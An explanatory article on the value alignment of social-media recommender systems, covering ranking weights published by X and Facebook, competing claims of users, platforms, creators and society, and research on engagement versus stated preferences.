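# Value alignment of recommender systems: whose values a feed should serve and how users can set the trade-offs

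## How a feed orders posts and where values enter

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large collection to show a particular person and puts them in order. Social networks use them to arrange posts, news sites use them to arrange articles, and streaming services use them to suggest songs and films. Unlike a search engine, a recommender system needs no query from the user. On a social network, the feed is the ordered list of posts that the system produces and that appears when someone opens the app.

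No feed can show everything, so every feed puts some posts ahead of others. Research on the value alignment of recommender systems asks whether that order serves what people care about, which people it serves, and who gets to decide. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) define values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Values in this sense are general standards, such as caring, tradition or achievement. A preference is narrower, such as wanting to see one post rather than another. Researchers call a preference revealed when they infer it from behaviour and stated when the person tells them. The two can differ, since someone may sincerely say they want to read more science and still tap on celebrity gossip every evening.

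Stray and colleagues report that most recommender systems give priority to some form of engagement, though they also use many other signals. Engagement means recorded user behaviour, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time.

### From inventory to finished list

The process starts with the inventory, the set of items that can be ranked for one user at a given moment. On a social network, this is everything people have posted except what moderators and automatic filters have removed.

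A large platform has too many posts to examine closely on every visit, so a fast, rough step selects candidates. X (formerly Twitter), the best documented case, narrows more than 100 million posts to about 1,500, according to Business Today's *Decoding X's algorithm*, published in January 2026. Some candidates come from accounts the user follows, and others come from strangers whose posts a model has matched to the user's past behaviour.

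A slower, more accurate model then estimates how likely this user is to like each candidate, reply to it, send it to a friend, or report it. The system multiplies each probability by a number and adds up the results to get the post's score. It then sorts the posts by score to produce a provisional list.

Further rules then rearrange the list, and may show fewer posts by the same author or mix in advertisements. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of X's code that its author made with AI help, found that X selects 50 posts and shows 35. X selects the extra 15 because some safety checks run after ranking and will remove a few posts.

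### The weighted sum

The formula at the centre of all this is short:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Each p is the probability, as predicted by machine learning, that the user will take a certain action on the post. Each w is the weight on that action, which sets how much it counts relative to the others. People choose the weights, and they can give negative ones to unwelcome actions, such as reporting a post.

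Suppose there are two posts and three actions. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph, which people tend to like and leave alone. Post B is a provocative opinion about parking, which draws fewer likes and more replies. (The probabilities are invented.)

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.025 |

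Suppose a like has a weight of 0.5 and a repost has a weight of 1. If a reply has a weight of 13.5, post A (the photograph) scores 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.305 and post B (the argument about parking) scores 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.3375 = 0.3875, so post B comes first. If a reply has a weight of 5, post A scores 0.22 and post B scores 0.175, so post A comes first. The order flips when the weight on replies crosses 8, even though the user's habits and the model's predictions stay the same.

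Multiplying every weight by ten would change nothing, because both scores would grow tenfold. Only the ratios between weights matter.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", with more exchanges between friends and family and less passive scrolling through videos and articles. Facebook's engineers had to turn this statement of values into numbers. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in The Washington Post in October 2021, based on internal documents, that since 2017 Facebook had counted an emoji reaction, including the heart and the angry face, as worth five likes.

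Choosing a reaction takes slightly more effort than tapping "like", so it is plausibly a better sign of how much a post mattered to someone. But in 2019 Facebook's own data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight in steps and in September 2020 set the angry reaction's weight to zero. One can endorse Facebook's 2018 aim and still think the weight of five was a mistake, because it rested on a guess that strong feeling and meaningful contact go together.

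### What X has published

Twitter released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called it a standard engagement-prediction system. He considered the weights the most important part because no major platform had published its engagement formula before. Twitter adjusted the weights too often to keep them in the code, so it stored them elsewhere and had to publish them separately.

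In the first version of Twitter's open-source algorithm, a like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1, a reply 27, and a reply that the author answered 75, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Twitter soon halved the weight of a reply to 13.5 but kept a like at 0.5 and a retweet at 1, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

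Those numbers are history. On 20 January 2026 X published the code of a new system built around a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) records Elon Musk's promise to repeat the exercise every four weeks. X's notes for the new system, as quoted by helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, claim to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That is easy to misread. The learned model replaced hand-made rules for predicting what people will do. It did not replace the hand-set weights, and X published its working values for those only on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them:

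| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing in the ordinary way | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
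| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted chance that this viewer will act, not a count of what other people have already done. Within a day people were saying that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), and X's developers added a comment to the code to correct them. The developers also pointed out that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to affect the score noticeably. If a report is exactly a thousand times less likely, its term in the sum cancels a little under half of the like term.

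Each weight depends partly on how much X wants the action and partly on a correction for how rare the action is, so the weights alone don't show how much X values each action. For example, a copied link has forty times the weight of a like, but some of that difference corrects for how rarely people copy links.

Comparing one pair of actions over time is safer, provided people's habits have not shifted much. A reply was worth 54 likes in the first version of 2023, 27 after the revision and 10 in August 2026. JOPR found that X has also added an exception that raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. This may mean that X now wants conversation among acquaintances more than conversation in general.

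According to unconfirmed figures in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who goes through each release with an AI system, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −55.72 in the latest release he covers. By the same figures, the penalty grew relative to a direct message, whose weight stayed at 5, but shrank relative to a like, whose weight had risen to 0.708. A predicted "not interested" went from outweighing about 86 equally probable likes to outweighing about 79.

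Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld from the release the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules, saying that publishing them would help spammers. Outsiders also cannot check that X's servers run the published numbers, as several readers objected under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The release is still the most detailed account of a working ranker that any large platform has given.

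### Four places where a value can enter

The weights get most of the attention, but a value can enter at any stage of the process.

The system filters out ineligible posts before it scores the rest. X's *the-algorithm* lists the purposes of the older system's visibility filters as legal compliance, product quality, user trust and protecting revenue, a mixture of the public's interests and the company's. The current filters are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A spam detector that catches nearly all spam will also catch some innocent posts, and X accepts that error when it recommends a stranger's post but not when the user follows the author. So one person may see a post that the system hides from another. Whether wrongly hiding a post is worse than showing spam is a value judgement, and X makes it differently for the two audiences.

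Values also enter through the choice of what to predict, because an action the model does not predict cannot receive a weight. Narayanan noticed that Twitter's 2023 formula appeared to leave out viewing time, and he approved, arguing that people slow down to stare at trash they would never share. In X's August 2026 code, each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to the score, so a post predicted to hold someone for two minutes gains about as much as it would from a like predicted with certainty. Nearly everything on X's list of predictions is something a person does inside the app, and nothing on it measures whether they learned something or were glad an hour later to have read the post. Some researchers have therefore tried weighting the values a post expresses instead of the actions it provokes.

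Values enter through the weights, which include Facebook's five, Twitter's 27 and multipliers for certain authors. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned that this did not mean two to four times the audience, because a score affects reach through a long chain of reactions by users.

The last step applies limits to the finished list. In the August 2026 code, the first post by an author keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. One post by a little-known author can move up to around the fifteenth or sixteenth position. Another rule spreads similar posts apart, which sacrifices some predicted engagement. Scoring posts one at a time could not produce these effects, because variety and a fair chance for newcomers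 depend on the list as a whole.

A platform can often pursue the same goal in several of these ways. To reduce hostile arguments, it could remove hostile posts, train a model to predict hostility, lower the weight on replies, or cap the number of heated threads in one list. Removing posts silences their authors, while lowering the weight on replies also ranks friendly conversations lower.

### Newest first

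Chronological order, which many people regard as the neutral alternative, also reflects values. It supports transparency and control, because readers can easily understand it and can change what they see by following or unfollowing someone, while the operator has fewer ways to influence the order. But it puts all the weight in the ranking formula on the time of posting, which favors people who post a lot and people who are awake when their readers are. An author who posts eight times in a morning gets eight places in the feed, all above a friend's single post from the night before saying that her child was born.

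Twitter's engineers explained why they rank tweets in a 2019 post on the blog of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Company metrics and surveys showed that when the "best" tweets came first, users were more satisfied, had more conversations and were more likely to come back. The engineers did not distinguish between satisfaction, which presumably benefits users, and return visits, which benefit Twitter at least as much.

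Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises a study of nearly 5,000 X users. The study suggests that switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one may move people's political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the shift persists after they switch back.

### How this became an alignment problem

Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing value-sensitive design in the 1990s, well before anyone spoke of aligning a feed. The approach holds that the values of all stakeholders, meaning everyone a design choice affects, should shape the design from the start. For a feed, the stakeholders are the users, the creators of posts, the platform, the advertisers, and people who never open the app but are affected by it.

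Alignment researchers worry that an AI system will pursue the objective its builders specify even when it differs from what they intended, because builders cannot specify the right action for every case. A feed that optimizes for engagement fits this description well. In *What Are You Optimizing For?* (2021), Stray, Vendrov and colleagues made this connection explicit and examined cases in which companies had changed a recommender system to promote diversity, fairness, well-being or accuracy. The companies usually had people label examples, then trained a classifier on the labels. This often worked, but companies addressed one problem at a time and seldom involved users or other stakeholders. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues proposed using methods from alignment research to learn values from those people directly.

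Stray and colleagues argued in a 2022 paper that a platform cannot leave values out just by avoiding harm, because its ranker still needs an objective. A news recommender that excludes every false story must still choose among the true ones, and a feed that stops maximising engagement has to maximise something else. The paper lists about thirty candidate values, from privacy and accuracy to entertainment and tradition. Several of them conflict; for example, a platform that infers from someone's behaviour that they may be ill could help them early, but doing so would intrude on their privacy.

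## Whose values have a claim on the feed

Privacy and usefulness can conflict for a single user, and other conflicts arise between people. A music service can play only one song next, but the listener may want another hit, a new singer needs someone to try her first song, and the company would like to play whatever costs it least.

Academic research on recommender systems mostly avoided this problem by counting only the person who receives the recommendations. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, wrote that assumption down as a condition on the ranking. Let r(u, i) be user u's response to item i, such as a rating, and let f(u, i) be the score the system gives that item. If the system serves only the user, then for any two items i and j:

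if r(u, i) ≥ r(u, j), then f(u, i) ≥ f(u, j)

A ranking that serves only the user never scores an item she likes more below one she likes less. This may not hold when the operator promotes a new seller out of fairness, or a product with a higher profit margin. Abdollahpouri and colleagues call a system multistakeholder when its ranking represents the interests of several parties in this way. X's feed is an example because it moves one post by a little-known author above posts with higher scores.

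Some researchers count three parties: the people who receive recommendations, the people who supply the items, and the company that runs the system. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, add society. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, also include people less directly involved in supplying or receiving items. For example, a songwriter earns royalties when a service recommends someone else's recording of her song, and a child gets a book that a system recommended to his teacher. Milano and colleagues concede that designers can rarely identify everyone a recommendation affects, so designers have to say where they draw the line. Four parties are enough to show the main disagreements: the user, the platform, creators, and society, including people who never open the app. One person often belongs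 to several of these groups.

### The user's claim

The user's case looks like the simplest of the four:

1. A feed takes up a person's time and attention, and it affects what she knows and how she feels.
2. People have the right to decide how to spend their own time and attention, so long as they don't harm others.
3. So a feed should serve its user, so long as this doesn't harm others.

However, a recommender can change what people want as well as discover it. Someone who watches chess videos for a month because the feed kept offering them may end up really wanting them, and Milano and colleagues point out that it then becomes hard to tell whether the system served her interests or shaped them. Satisfying users' wants is therefore weak evidence that a platform serves their interests if it can produce those wants itself.

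A feed can shape its users' tastes, but their values still have a claim on it. Parents, schools and friends shape people's tastes too, and adults still get to decide for themselves. It would also be odd if a company could weaken a user's claim by manipulating her. The feed's influence does make her behaviour inside it weak evidence of what she wants, so designers need to look for other evidence as well.

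### Six ways to serve one person

The argument depends on what "serve" means. Daniel, for example, lies in bed most nights watching clips of strangers shouting at each other about politics. He has told the app that he wants less of this, and he would sleep better without any of it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could align with, and they would give Daniel different feeds.

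One option is to follow his instructions. But if the only setting he can find is "fewer political videos", a feed that applies it literally will drop the election explainer he enjoyed and keep the shouting matches about dog owners, which aren't political. Gabriel's example of this failure is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for.

A system that followed Daniel's expressed intentions would work out that he meant something like "stop winding me up before bed". This is harder to build, because the system has to understand context. It can also go wrong when the intention is based on a mistake. For example, Daniel may blame politics when the problem is looking at a screen at midnight.

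A feed that followed Daniel's revealed preferences would give him more of the clips, because he watches them to the end. An engagement feed does roughly this. Gabriel objects on practical grounds that many different sets of wants could explain the same behaviour. Daniel may enjoy the clips, or be keeping track of the other side, or be unable to sleep and watching whatever comes up. Gabriel also doubts that behaviour should be the guide, because people want things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or giving too little weight to the future, and some people want to harm others. Following the economist Amartya Sen, he adds that people who have had few good options learn to expect little. If Daniel's feed has been like this for years, he may no longer expect to find anything better there.

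Gabriel uses the term "informed preference" for what a person would want if he were rational and knew the facts. If Daniel saw a chart of his viewing next to a chart of his sleep, he would probably stop watching at eleven. But he might also decide that the clips are worth being tired for. Gabriel, citing David Hume, notes that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, including a self-destructive one.

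If the system aims at Daniel's interests, or well-being, his sleep counts whether or not he cares about it, so the feed holds back the clips at night even if he has seen the charts. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about the ingredients of well-being, such as health, security, education and relationships, than about which goals are rational. But he includes autonomy among these ingredients, so a feed that overrules Daniel to protect his sleep damages one of his interests to serve another.

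Finally, the system could align with values, which for Gabriel means doing what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Daniel might believe that citizens should follow politics and treat their opponents decently, so the feed could show him sober reporting on the same disputes. Aligning with values also means considering other people, including the strangers in the clips. Gabriel prefers this option because moral principles can combine the other options. Mill's harm principle, for example, leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Choosing this option still leaves open which principles the system should follow and who chooses them.

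Only revealed preference clearly supports showing another clip. But the example is one-sided, because Daniel's stated wish agrees with what is good for his health. A nurse who comes home from a late shift might say she ought to read more about foreign policy, watch baking videos instead, and sleep soundly. Her behaviour is a better guide to her interests than her words. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not sufficient for alignment. That seems right, but the nurse's case is a reason to keep them as evidence.

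### Is it paternalistic to override behaviour?

If the designers do hold back Daniel's clips, a critic will call this paternalism, because Daniel is an adult who chose to watch, and a company that has never met him has decided it knows better.

The critic can draw on a dispute in economics over "nudging", which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed. Nudging means presenting choices so that people tend to pick what they would prefer if they had the facts right. It assumes that people have consistent, true preferences beneath their muddled choices, which its critics doubt. Milano and colleagues add that looking for such preferences requires comparing how a person chooses under different presentations, and knowing something about her background knowledge and reasoning. Designers of recommender systems find these conditions much harder to meet.

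Defenders of overriding behaviour can reply that engagement ranking already overrides what people say. Daniel asked for fewer clips and the feed went on showing them. According to *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023), Facebook tried showing people less of what users had called "bad for the world" but cancelled the change because people used Facebook less, putting their behaviour ahead of their stated views. Designers also have no neutral order to fall back on, because "any recommendation is a nudging, and any nudging embeds values", as *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, 2020) argues.

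This reply only partly works. Paternalism means overriding someone for their own good, and a company that ignores Daniel's request in order to keep him watching isn't acting for his good. That is arguably worse, but one company's disregard for what people say doesn't entitle another to overrule them for their own good. The better defence of holding back the clips is that Daniel asked for it, and carrying out his request isn't paternalistic.

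The charge has force when a person's words and behaviour agree and the designers override both. Stray and colleagues consider a user who wants to see dieting videos, on a platform that can infer that she has an eating disorder. Research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people like her. Stray and colleagues ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to thwart her, and they leave the question open. A plausible rule is that the further designers depart from what someone both says and does, the more serious the harm must be and the stronger the evidence for it. An eating disorder might meet that standard, though a bad night's sleep probably doesn't.

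Milano and colleagues argue in their 2020 review that leaving users to resolve the problem by adjusting the feed themselves can shift responsibility onto people who can't manage the settings, so that the most expert users get the most protection. Users also reveal information through their settings, since someone who filters out a subject tells the company that she may find it distressing.

### The platform's claim

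1. The company built the service and pays to run it.
2. Whoever builds and pays for a service may decide what it offers, as a newspaper editor decides what goes on the front page.
3. Anyone who dislikes the result can leave.
4. So the company may rank posts as it sees fit.

Stray and colleagues accept that every recommender must be useful to its operator by some measure, even if that measure isn't profit. Someone also has to pay for the service, and often it isn't the user. Abdollahpouri and colleagues give the example of OpenTable, where diners book for free and restaurants pay for each reservation.

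The third premise is the weak one. People join a network because other people are on it, so leaving can mean losing touch with friends or giving up an audience. The company's interests can also conflict with the user's. As Milano and colleagues observe, a dating service user who meets her perfect match is likely to leave, so the best recommendation for her may be bad for the business. The comparison with an editor is also flawed, because a front page openly presents an editor's judgement, while many feeds carry labels such as "Recommended for you". Burke and colleagues found a rare admission, at the bottom of Spotify's page about its recommendations, that the cost of content or whether Spotify can make money from it may influence what it recommends.

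A defender of the platform can give up the third premise and keep much of the conclusion. If leaving is hard, that is a reason to limit the owner's freedom, much as the law limits what landlords can do, but not to abolish it. A company must cover its costs to keep serving users, and users benefit from a choice between networks with different characters. The owner therefore still has a claim to a viable business and an editorial style, though how far courts protect that style is a legal matter. This claim doesn't include a right to pass off the company's interest as personal advice. The newspaper comparison also implies duties. Stray and colleagues report that many authors hold the designers of news recommenders to responsibilities like those of news editors.

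### The creators' claim

1. Without creators, a social network would have nothing to rank.
2. The ranking affects how many people see a creator's work and, for some creators, how much they earn.
3. People who contribute to a shared enterprise and depend on its rules are entitled to fair rules.
4. So the ranking should treat creators fairly, even at some cost to users and the platform.

Rules that look neutral can greatly affect how much artists earn. Milano and colleagues, drawing on accounts from 2019, describe how Spotify pooled its subscribers' money and divided it among artists by number of streams. Suppose two subscribers pay €10 each, and ignore the company's share. One plays a pop star 90 times and the other plays an obscure harpist 10 times. The star collects €18 and the harpist €2, so €8 of the second subscriber's money goes to someone she never listened to. A track counted as a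 stream after 30 seconds, so any recommendation that kept someone listening that long also affected how the money was divided.

No creator is owed an audience. If a harpist gets a place in the list, another musician loses it, and the listener may hear something she wanted less. Creators who know how the ranking works can also game it. Burke and colleagues cite this as a reason platforms may discourage creators from learning how it works, and point to the history of search engine spam.

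These are good objections to guaranteeing anyone an audience, but creators can still ask for rules that apply to everyone alike and for enough exposure to show whether people like a newcomer's work. Exposure for newcomers also helps users. Milano and colleagues compare recommending a film that many people have rated highly with recommending one that is new to the catalogue. The popular film is the safer choice for tonight's viewer, but a service that always makes the safer choice gathers no data on the new film, and later viewers get worse recommendations. Streaming companies also have a reason to give obscure artists exposure, because artists who get none have little reason to stay.

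### Society's claim

1. A feed affects people who never chose to use it.
2. People may demand protection from harm that others impose on them without their consent.
3. Users, platforms and creators often have too little reason to prevent this harm on their own.
4. So the ranking should take it into account.

Milano and colleagues mention a wildlife reserve on a route that an app keeps recommending, and a population whose herd immunity falls after vaccine misinformation spreads on a social platform. This argument can't settle how much harm feeds do to other people, which is an empirical question. The third premise doesn't require anyone to be malicious. For example, each shopper may prefer the cheaper product in single-use plastic, even though the shoppers together would prefer less plastic waste.

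Bernstein and colleagues want feeds to promote societal values, but they ask whether a single chief executive should decide which ones count. Ranking probable disinformation lower also demotes some material that part of the population trusts and wants. They note that American courts have treated chilling speech as worse for society than allowing most distasteful speech. They also cite the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who argued that marginalised groups lack equal access to public debate and need to form publics of their own. An engagement feed may help such groups find each other, but it can also help people who want to harass them. Milano and colleagues warn in their 2020 review that governments could use filters presented as ethical to keep citizens from politically sensitive material.

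Bernstein and colleagues argue that today's feeds mainly promote the individual user's agency, enjoyment and stimulation, and that making the choice of values explicit would let people outside the company debate it. Gabriel likewise thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, without first identifying the one true morality. Course material from Stanford University lists the related idea of aligning a system with standards that suit its social role and that its stakeholders have negotiated. These are good reasons not to leave society out altogether, but they don't settle who decides when the negotiation fails.

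The case for preventing harm to others is strong, because the argument for letting a user decide covers only choices that don't harm others. Promoting social ideals is more contentious. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) suggests that society or the law might require a music service to treat local music fairly or to represent female artists fairly. A listener who prefers foreign bands isn't obviously harming anyone, so a rule that changes what she hears needs a justification beyond the harm principle, and probably a process in which she had a say.

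### A list of values and the people who made it

To negotiate at all, the parties need some shared vocabulary. Stray and colleagues drew up their list of values partly to provide one. The journal version has 32 entries under six themes:

| Theme | Values |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | Usefulness; control; agency, autonomy and efficacy |
| Well-being | Well-being; connection; physical health; mental health; community and belonging; recognition; self-expression; care, compassion and empathy; personal growth; inspiration and awe; entertainment |
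| Legal and human rights | Privacy; freedom of expression; liberty; fairness, equality and equity; accessibility and inclusiveness; transparency and explainability; accountability |
| Public discourse | Accuracy; diversity; knowledge; civic engagement; tolerance and constructive discourse |
| Safety | Safety and security |
| Societal values | Progress; labour; tradition and history; environmental sustainability; duty |

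They started from four existing compilations: a survey of AI ethics policy documents, a large BBC study of users, a set of well-being measures relevant to AI, and a process for ethical design from the engineering association IEEE. They then held a workshop with about 40 people through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with roughly 100 member organisations from industry, universities, civil society and the media. They added every value that came up in the discussions, in a short follow-up survey, or in the literature participants recommended, and then merged and edited the entries over several rounds.

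Of the 29 participants who described themselves beforehand, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Almost all were US-based. The authors expected this and drew on feminist care ethics, African philosophical traditions that emphasise bonds between people, and a set of "techno-moral virtues" meant to apply globally. They acknowledge that their list of values isn't universal. Several of them worked for Meta, Google or Spotify, which gave them rare knowledge of how large recommenders operate but also gave three platform companies some influence over the list. Ordinary users' views came mainly from earlier research, such as the BBC's.

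The entries under "societal values" got the least support. Stray and colleagues report that neither the workshop participants nor the literature treated them as particularly relevant to online platforms, and that their importance varies considerably between cultures. Participants at a workshop in Jakarta or Lagos might have put much more emphasis on tradition and duty.

People can agree that a feed should be fair but disagree about how it should rank items. Creators who ask for fairness want exposure, while users who ask for it want recommendations as good as everyone else's. Engagement is similarly ambiguous. Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour thought to correlate with value "to the user, the platform, or other stakeholders", so a company can cite rising engagement as a sign of value without saying who benefits. Stray and colleagues also list processes for resolving trade-offs among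 stakeholders as an open problem. According to research that Burke and colleagues cite, practitioners usually have little leeway to consult stakeholders widely, even when they think it would be valuable.

### One post, four parties

Suppose a freelance reporter films two parents shouting at each other at a school board meeting in Daniel's town. The board votes that evening to close the school. The reporter posts a clip of the argument and mentions the vote at the end. One of the parents, Ruth, has no account on the network. The clip is a candidate for Daniel's feed at 11.40 at night.

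Much of the conflict is about when the clip appears, who sees it and what it emphasises. Each party would get something if the feed showed people in the town a calmer clip about the vote the next morning, but the reporter would probably lose viewers and the platform would lose some viewing time.

| Party | What it could gain | What it could lose | Where it agrees with others | Where it conflicts with others |
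|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (Daniel) | News of a vote that affects his town | Sleep, and the calmer feed he asked for | With Ruth: less of the shouting | With the platform and the reporter: he doesn't want it tonight |
| Platform | Viewing time and advertising revenue | Daniel, if he gets fed up and deletes the app | With the reporter: show the clip widely. With Daniel: he should like the app enough to stay | With Ruth: the row attracts viewers well beyond the town |
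| Creator (the reporter) | An audience, income and a name for local reporting | Reach, if the ranking holds the clip back | With the platform: show the clip widely. With residents: people should hear about the vote | With Daniel about tonight. With Ruth about leading with the row |
| Society (residents, and Ruth, who isn't a user) | Residents learn that the school will close | Ruth's privacy, and goodwill between neighbours | With Daniel: less of the shouting. With the reporter: report the vote | With the platform and the reporter: strangers have no need to see the row |

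## What clicks and survey answers say about what users want

Daniel asked for a calmer feed. If he watches the clip of the school board argument to the end, the platform will have conflicting evidence about what he wants. Anyone deciding how to balance his wishes against the reporter's or the platform's first has to work out what his wishes are.

Platforms rely mostly on behaviour because they have so much data on it. Someone who never answers a survey still produces hundreds of scrolls, pauses and taps in an evening. Economists have also traditionally trusted choices more than survey answers, since people may not act on what they say. But choices are good evidence of what people want only if people choose what they want, and people often don't when they are on their phones late at night.

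### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly all of a bowl of potato chips. The host wants her to enjoy herself, so he refills the bowl. She may be delighted, or she may have been hoping he would take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, he could have refilled it without worrying.

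They turn this into a mathematical model of a person going through a feed one post at a time. She has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current post, and if that post appeals to it, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If the post doesn't appeal to it, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. The model has four quantities:

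- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could otherwise do in the time one post takes.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self wants more.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", from the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

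A session has two parts. While she is interested, she gains v − W from each post, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) posts on average. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when a post fails to hook her. That takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one costs her W. So:

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The user's reflective self also decides whether to open the app. She can foresee how sessions tend to go and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. The platform can count the posts she views but can't observe the benefit.

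Here is an example with invented numbers, in which W is 1 throughout.

| Feed | v | q | p | Posts viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Interesting for longer | 1.6 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Harder to stop | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Much harder to stop | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Harder still | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

When sessions average eight posts, the user may be getting a benefit of 4.8 or none, and the platform can't tell which from session length. If the platform kept making its feed harder to stop scrolling, sessions would grow from five posts to eight, and then the user would quit "cold turkey", as Kleinberg and colleagues put it.

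A feed that hooks users somewhat can serve them better than one that never does, because posts that are hard to resist are often more enjoyable too. Suppose that v rises with p, so that v = 1.6 + 0.8p. The user is then best off when p is 0.5, where she views six posts and gains 4, compared with 3 when nothing hooks her. Engagement keeps rising beyond that point and peaks when p is about 0.87, where she views between eleven and twelve posts and gains nothing.

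Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the most beneficial, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per post. The problem can therefore arise even when users aren't acting on impulse. For example, a man with a dripping tap might need one short repair video but get a ten-part series, and watch every part because he still wants to fix the tap. They also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Large social networks seem unlikely to meet both conditions.

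In this model the platform aims only to make its users happy. It fails because it assumes that users' behaviour shows what they prefer, so a charity that ranked posts by clicks would make the same mistake. Commercial motives may make the problem worse, but removing them wouldn't solve it.

Kleinberg and colleagues don't fit their model to data, though. The model also assumes which self counts as the person, and the nurse with the baking videos might reasonably object. And it assumes that users predict their own sessions correctly. Someone who thinks every night that she will stop after five minutes could keep opening the app for years even though it leaves her worse off.

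### What the ranking on Twitter and X picked out

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied whether people's behaviour on a real platform matches what they want by asking 806 American Twitter users about tweets from their own feeds in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and reported what the author seemed to feel, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like this one. For political tweets, they also reported whether the author was hostile to the other side and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side. The researchers preregistered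 their hypotheses and main analysis.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Measure | Ranked tweets compared with newest |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
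| Hostility towards the opposing side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Readers reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness after reading the ranked tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to be happier and less angry, because platforms tend to keep the rankings that bring people back.

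Across all subjects, people liked the ranked tweets slightly better, so engagement carries some information about what they want. On politics, however, they preferred the newest tweets, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranking. For political tweets, at least, time spent is a poor measure of what people say they want.

Milli and colleagues then built a feed from stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

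Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, so the result isn't a clear win for asking people what they want. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers also found no significant difference between this list and Twitter's ranking in how readers felt about either side. Many people seem not to mind political abuse when it comes from their own side.

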